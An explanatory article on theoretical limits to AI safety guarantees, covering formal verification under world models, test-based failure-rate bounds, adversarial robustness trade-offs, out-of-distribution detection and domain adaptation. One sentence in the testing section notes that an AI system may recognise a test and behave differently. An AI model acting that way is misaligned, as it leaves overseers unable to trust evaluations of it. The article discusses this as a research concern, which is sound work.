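A self-driving car gives a simple example. Suppose the specification is that it must never hit a stationary obstacle. The world model says that the car travels at no more than 20 metres per second, reacts within half a second, and can slow down by at least 5 metres per second every second. It then needs at most

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 50 metres

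to stop. If the verifier proves that the software always keeps at least 50 metres clear ahead, the car is safe in every situation that the model covers. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, and stopping would take 110 metres. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false.

The proposal doesn't require a complete model of the world. Developers can use pessimistic assumptions, such as that the road is always icy, or a distribution over several models. If the road is icy on 1 percent of trips and the proof covers all the others, the chance of a violation on any trip is at most 1 percent. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of ice. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that a factor missing from a model doesn't widen its margins of error, because it doesn't appear in the calculation.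 A formal check on the model's assumptions would need assumptions of its own, and Fauriat borrows the slogan to describe this problem as a "meta-level no-free-lunch".

In a passage quoted on the introductory website AISafety.info, Dalrymple also reads the no free lunch theorems as showing that solving every possible problem is "too easy" under worst-case assumptions, because brute-force search is already optimal. If a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes, any method may have to open all of them, so opening them in order is as good as any other method in the worst case. People usually take the theorems to show that solving every possible problem is too hard.

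We can do better on average only if we know which boxes are more likely to contain the prize. Dalrymple concludes that progress requires average-case evaluation, which is harder because the answer depends on the distribution.

A system can also be safe or truthful in trivial ways. A filter that always returns its default answer never violates its standard, and a model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. But developers need a system that is useful in likely conditions and stays safe in all the conditions the world model allows.

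### Judging a safety claim based on tests

Suppose a system goes through 10,000 test scenarios without a harmful action. If the scenarios are independent random draws from the situations the system will meet in use, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.03 percent. A system with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. This calculation needs no prior over target functions, so the no free lunch theorem doesn't weaken it. But a system just under that limit would still fail about 300 times a day if people used it a million times a day.

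The assumption that tests are drawn at random from real use matters more than the number of tests. If use differs from testing by a total variation distance of 2 percent, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 2.03 percent. Running ten times as many tests would lower it only to about 2.003 percent. The developer would then learn more by studying how people use the system, or by testing the situations in which a failure would be worst.

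When a developer cites tests as evidence that an AI system is safe or truthful, the theorem gives a reason to ask why the tested situations should be informative about the others. Under a uniform prior they wouldn't be, however many tests the system had passed. The theorem can't show whether the developer's answer is good, because that depends on facts about the system and its users. It also applies equally to crash tests and drug trials, so it gives no special reason to distrust tests of AI. A stronger reason is that an AI system, unlike a car's crumple zone, may recognise a test and behave differently, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about its aims.

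## Theorems on adversarial robustness and unfamiliar inputs

A system can pass thousands of random tests and still fail when someone searches for its weak points. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier confidently mislabels it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change the attacker could make within some limit.

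Two well-known theorems about this problem have had "no free lunch" in their titles. Both concern particular kinds of data, whereas Wolpert's theorem averages over all target functions. They hold even when the learner is given the exact data distribution.

### Data with a built-in trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a data distribution for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The paper's first title was "There is no free lunch in adversarial robustness (but there are unexpected benefits)".

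Each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label, so its sign matches the label only 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average's sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. A very accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features.

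Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. That is enough to shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when it is −1. Their average then points to the wrong label 99.9 percent of the time.

A cleverer way of combining the features doesn't help. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of 99 percent errs on only 1 percent of inputs. The strong feature is wrong for 5 percent of inputs, so the classifier can err on at most a fifth of these. When the two kinds of feature disagree, its prediction therefore matches the weak ones at least 80 percent of the time.

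The attacker can create this disagreement at will. An input with a correct strong feature and shifted weak ones looks exactly like an ordinary input with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature. The classifier sides with the weak features again, and this time it is wrong. It gets at most 20 percent of these inputs right, and they make up 95 percent of the total, which gives a robust accuracy of 19 percent. (Allowing for errors on the other inputs doesn't raise this limit.) In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's standard error rate is δ,

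robust accuracy ≤ δ × p ÷ (1 − p).

With p at 0.95, a classifier with 96 percent standard accuracy can have at most 76 percent robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 percent on both, so it gives up 1 point of standard accuracy and gains at least 19 points of robust accuracy.

More data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because the proof, unlike Wolpert's, doesn't depend on the learner lacking information. The classifiers also aren't equally good. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a simple type of classifier, ordinary training gives robust accuracy below 1 percent, while adversarial training finds the classifier that scores 95 percent on both standard and robust accuracy. Adversarial training alters inputs to fool the classifier throughout training and trains it to label them correctly.

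A trade-off also appeared in real image networks. Adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full datasets. The "unexpected benefits" of the first title are that robust networks rely on features that make more sense to people.

### Concentration of measure

In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2018) proved a broader result, which appeared at a conference in 2019 as the "Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness". It relies on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional distributions that most points lie near any set that isn't tiny.

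Suppose a picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel's value independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each picture is a point in 784 dimensions, and its typical distance from the centre is √784 = 28. If a classifier errs on 1 percent of these points, a classical theorem gives a lower limit on the share of points within a distance ε of an error:

share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + ε).

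Here Φ(z) is the probability that a single pixel has a value below z, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. So at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 4.65. Those distances are only 8 and 17 percent of a typical point's distance from the centre.

These numbers come from the arrangement of errors that is best for the classifier, in which it errs exactly when one particular pixel is above 2.33. That pixel is above 0 in half of all pictures, so a move of 2.33 is enough to turn them into errors. It is above −2.33 in 99 percent of pictures, so a move of 4.65 is enough for those. Any other arrangement leaves at least as many pictures close to an error. The distances don't depend on the number of pixels, but the typical length of a picture as a vector grows with that number, so the moves are relatively small in high dimensions.

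Better accuracy improves robustness only slowly. If the classifier errs on one point in a million instead of one in a hundred, at least half of all points still lie within a distance of 4.75 from an error.

Dohmatob extends this to any class of inputs whose distribution satisfies a certain inequality. Bell curves satisfy it, and so do uniform distributions on spheres. If the class has a noise level σ and the classifier errs on a share e of it, the guarantee begins at attacks of size

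σ × √(2 ln(1/e)),

and at twice that size robust accuracy is at most e. With σ = 1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the two sizes are 3.03 and 6.07, somewhat larger than the exact values for the bell curve. The theorem assumes that inputs are concentrated in this way and that the classifier makes some errors. It doesn't restrict which labels are likely, and it allows a learner to be right 99.9999 percent of the time on unaltered inputs, which Wolpert's uniform prior would make practically impossible.

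Dohmatob also applies the result to attacks that may change every pixel by a limited amount, the kind that most robustness tests use. The paper divides the critical size by the square root of the number of pixels, which assumes that an attacker can always spread a change evenly over all of them. This step is wrong because a classifier may err only when one particular pixel's value is too high, in which case changing the other 783 pixels doesn't help the attacker.

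*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the correct value for the 784-pixel case. With an error rate of 5 percent and changes of up to one standard deviation per pixel, the best arrangement of errors leaves 74 percent of points safe. Under Dohmatob's formula, practically none would be safe.

### Measurements on real images

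Whether the theorem matters for photographs depends on how concentrated photographs are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, introduced a general method for estimating concentration from samples. In most settings, the best networks were far less robust than the estimated concentration would allow.

Prescott and colleagues improved the estimate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They searched for a region containing about 5 percent of the photographs, with as few others as possible within the attacker's reach. The best region they found and the photographs within reach of it together made up only 6.3 percent. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with 95 percent standard accuracy and nearly 94 percent robust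 accuracy. But the region's existence doesn't show that a learner could find a classifier whose errors all lie inside it.

Good networks also tend to err on photographs whose labels are uncertain. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only possible error regions that contain enough of these photographs. This lowers the estimated limit on robust accuracy; estimates based on concentration alone were as high as 90 percent in one setting.

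Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead measured the distance between classes in four datasets by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels in each. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is robust to changes smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

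| Dataset | Usual limit on attacks | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Among the rest, half the smallest distance between images with different labels exceeds the usual limit on perturbations in every dataset. They conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent in these tasks. The constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues don't have this separation. Their strong feature is sometimes wrong and their other features follow bell curves, which have no end points, so two inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close.

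However, the measured distances show only that some robust classifier exists for the images in the dataset, not that a learner could find a rule that also works on new images. Suppose someone generated 50,000 noise images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs and labelled them by coin flips. Almost certainly, every pair would differ by at least 0.9 in some value, so the images would pass the test, yet nobody could learn to label new ones. The proof uses the distance to the nearest possible cat, while a learner has only a finite number of cats to compare with.

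Yang and colleagues acknowledged this gap and looked for it in experiments. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93 percent on its training images but 44 percent on new ones. On images of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one method's robust accuracy from 54 to 62 percent and its standard accuracy from 92 to 94 percent. Both could not have risen under a strict trade-off, so at least some of the lost accuracy came from the training method.

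Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, the best networks may still rely on fragile features for their accuracy and would be less accurate without them.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by their accuracy against a standard set of attacks. The best CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The network's developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. RobustBench also ranks networks on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the best result at half the usual limit on attacks.

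| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, best from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All of these robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack might find more errors. A CIFAR-10 network built with a method called MeanSparse was first measured at 75.28 percent, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10 percent. The network that holds the ImageNet record uses the same method, so its reported accuracy may also be too high.

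The best robust CIFAR-10 network is about a point less accurate than the ordinary one in the table, but nearly 6 points less accurate than the best network of any kind. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design to isolate the effect of robust training. On average, the robust networks scored 4 to 14 points lower on standard accuracy, depending on the benchmark. These averages include many older networks, so they measure the accuracy lost so far, not the smallest loss possible.

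*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs of cats vary substantially in only about ten directions. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that an ordinary network confidently called cats. Most looked like noise, and they varied in about 3,060 directions. If the region the network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any photograph is close to an image the network would call a cat.

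Among the 18 networks tested, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250. A few of the images generated from the most robust networks were recognisable as animals. The correlation fits the other evidence that the main problem is what networks learn, not how photographs are distributed, though it doesn't prove that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

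### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Attackers start from inputs the network should recognise. A classifier may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as an X-ray sent to a network that classifies pets. Developers want it to flag these inputs instead of classifying them, a task known as out-of-distribution detection.

Lily Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that no detector of unfamiliar inputs is guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which ones matter. Any useful detector has to accept most ordinary photographs. Suppose, for example, that a camera gets stuck and repeatedly sends one of those accepted photographs. The repeated images are a new distribution, but a detector that looks at one image at a time will never flag them, so it does worse than one that flags 5 percent of images at random.

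*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems for particular scenarios, but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. It also establishes when detection can be learned in some practical cases.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes two obstacles to detecting unfamiliar inputs. One is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which makes perfect detection impossible. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8, and both are equally common. A detector that accepts numbers between 0.8 and 1 as familiar misses a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs, while one that rejects them turns away a fifth of the familiar ones. Either detector misclassifies 10 percent of all inputs, even if both distributions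 are known exactly.

The other obstacle can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose someone flips a coin for every 20-digit number to decide whether it counts as familiar, then shows a learner a million familiar numbers. The examples contain no information about whether a new number is familiar. This is Wolpert's situation again, with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as the labels.

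Real inputs have more structure than that. The paper also proves positive results. Several of the impossibility results no longer hold if the number of examples needed can vary from case to case, rather than one number having to be enough for every case. The paper also gives an algorithm for each case in which detection can be learned.

Developers can also supply the missing assumption. A factory that knows its usual camera faults can collect pictures of each and train an ordinary classifier to spot them. The classifier should recognise similar faults, but it is not guaranteed to detect a fault nobody thought of.

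### Adapting to a new setting

Sometimes developers know that the setting has changed and want the system to adjust, a problem researchers call domain adaptation. In a common version, they have labelled examples from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new.

Without further assumptions, it can be impossible to learn to label inputs from a new source using only labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new. Suppose a network has learned that bright spots on a scan mean disease, and a second hospital wants to use it with a different scanner. Bright spots might still mean disease there, or the new scanner might make healthy tissue bright and diseased tissue dark. The old labelled scans and the new unlabelled ones could be identical in both cases, while the correct label of every new scan is reversed. Any method's error rates in the two cases then add up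 to 100 percent, so in at least one case it mislabels at least half of the new scans. More unlabelled scans wouldn't help, but a few labelled ones from the new hospital would show which case it was.

A common assumption is that the correct label of each input stays the same and only how often each input occurs changes. If no input is more than five times as common in the new setting as in the old, a classifier's error rate can grow at most fivefold, for example from 1 to 5 percent. But if the new setting contains inputs that never occurred in the old one, there is no such limit.

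A more general bound from learning theory compares the rules that the learner may choose from:

new error ≤ old error + D + λ.

Here D is the largest difference between the two settings in how often any two of these rules disagree, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule has when its error rates in the two settings are added. The bound holds because the learned rule and the rule with the lowest combined error can disagree only a little in the old setting, where both are accurate, and D limits how much more they can disagree in the new one. If the old error is 2 percent, D is 5 percent and λ is 3 percent, the new error is at most 10 percent.

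Unlike the earlier bound for shifts between whole distributions of tasks, this one isn't affected by changes that don't alter how often the rules disagree. Developers can estimate D without labels from the new setting, but they can't estimate λ without them. In the hospital example, λ could be close to zero in the first world and very large in the second, and the available data couldn't distinguish the two worlds.

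### Which limits apply in practice

The limits on detection and adaptation apply to anyone who uses a system in a new setting without information about that setting. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the data are compatible with opposite answers. Getting the missing information often takes little effort, though. A hospital that checks 50 labelled scans before it switches on the network would almost certainly notice that the labels had reversed. Overlap is harder to deal with, because better training can't recover information that an input doesn't contain. Developers could look for another measurement that separates the two groups.

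The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe applies where accuracy depends on many faint clues that an attacker can easily change. Spam filtering may be closer to this than classifying photographs, because a sender can reword a message in many small ways. People classify photographs accurately without being vulnerable to tiny changes, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, so the human example doesn't show that the highest accuracy is compatible with robustness.

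Dohmatob's theorem would apply to any sufficiently concentrated collection of images, but measurements on standard datasets suggest that concentration explains little of networks' vulnerability to attacks within the usual limits. Engineers therefore have reason to keep looking for better training methods. They also need to test other kinds of attack, because Yang and colleagues warn that small changes to pixel values are only a small part of what an attacker could do. A network that withstands all such changes might still misread a road sign with a sticker on it.
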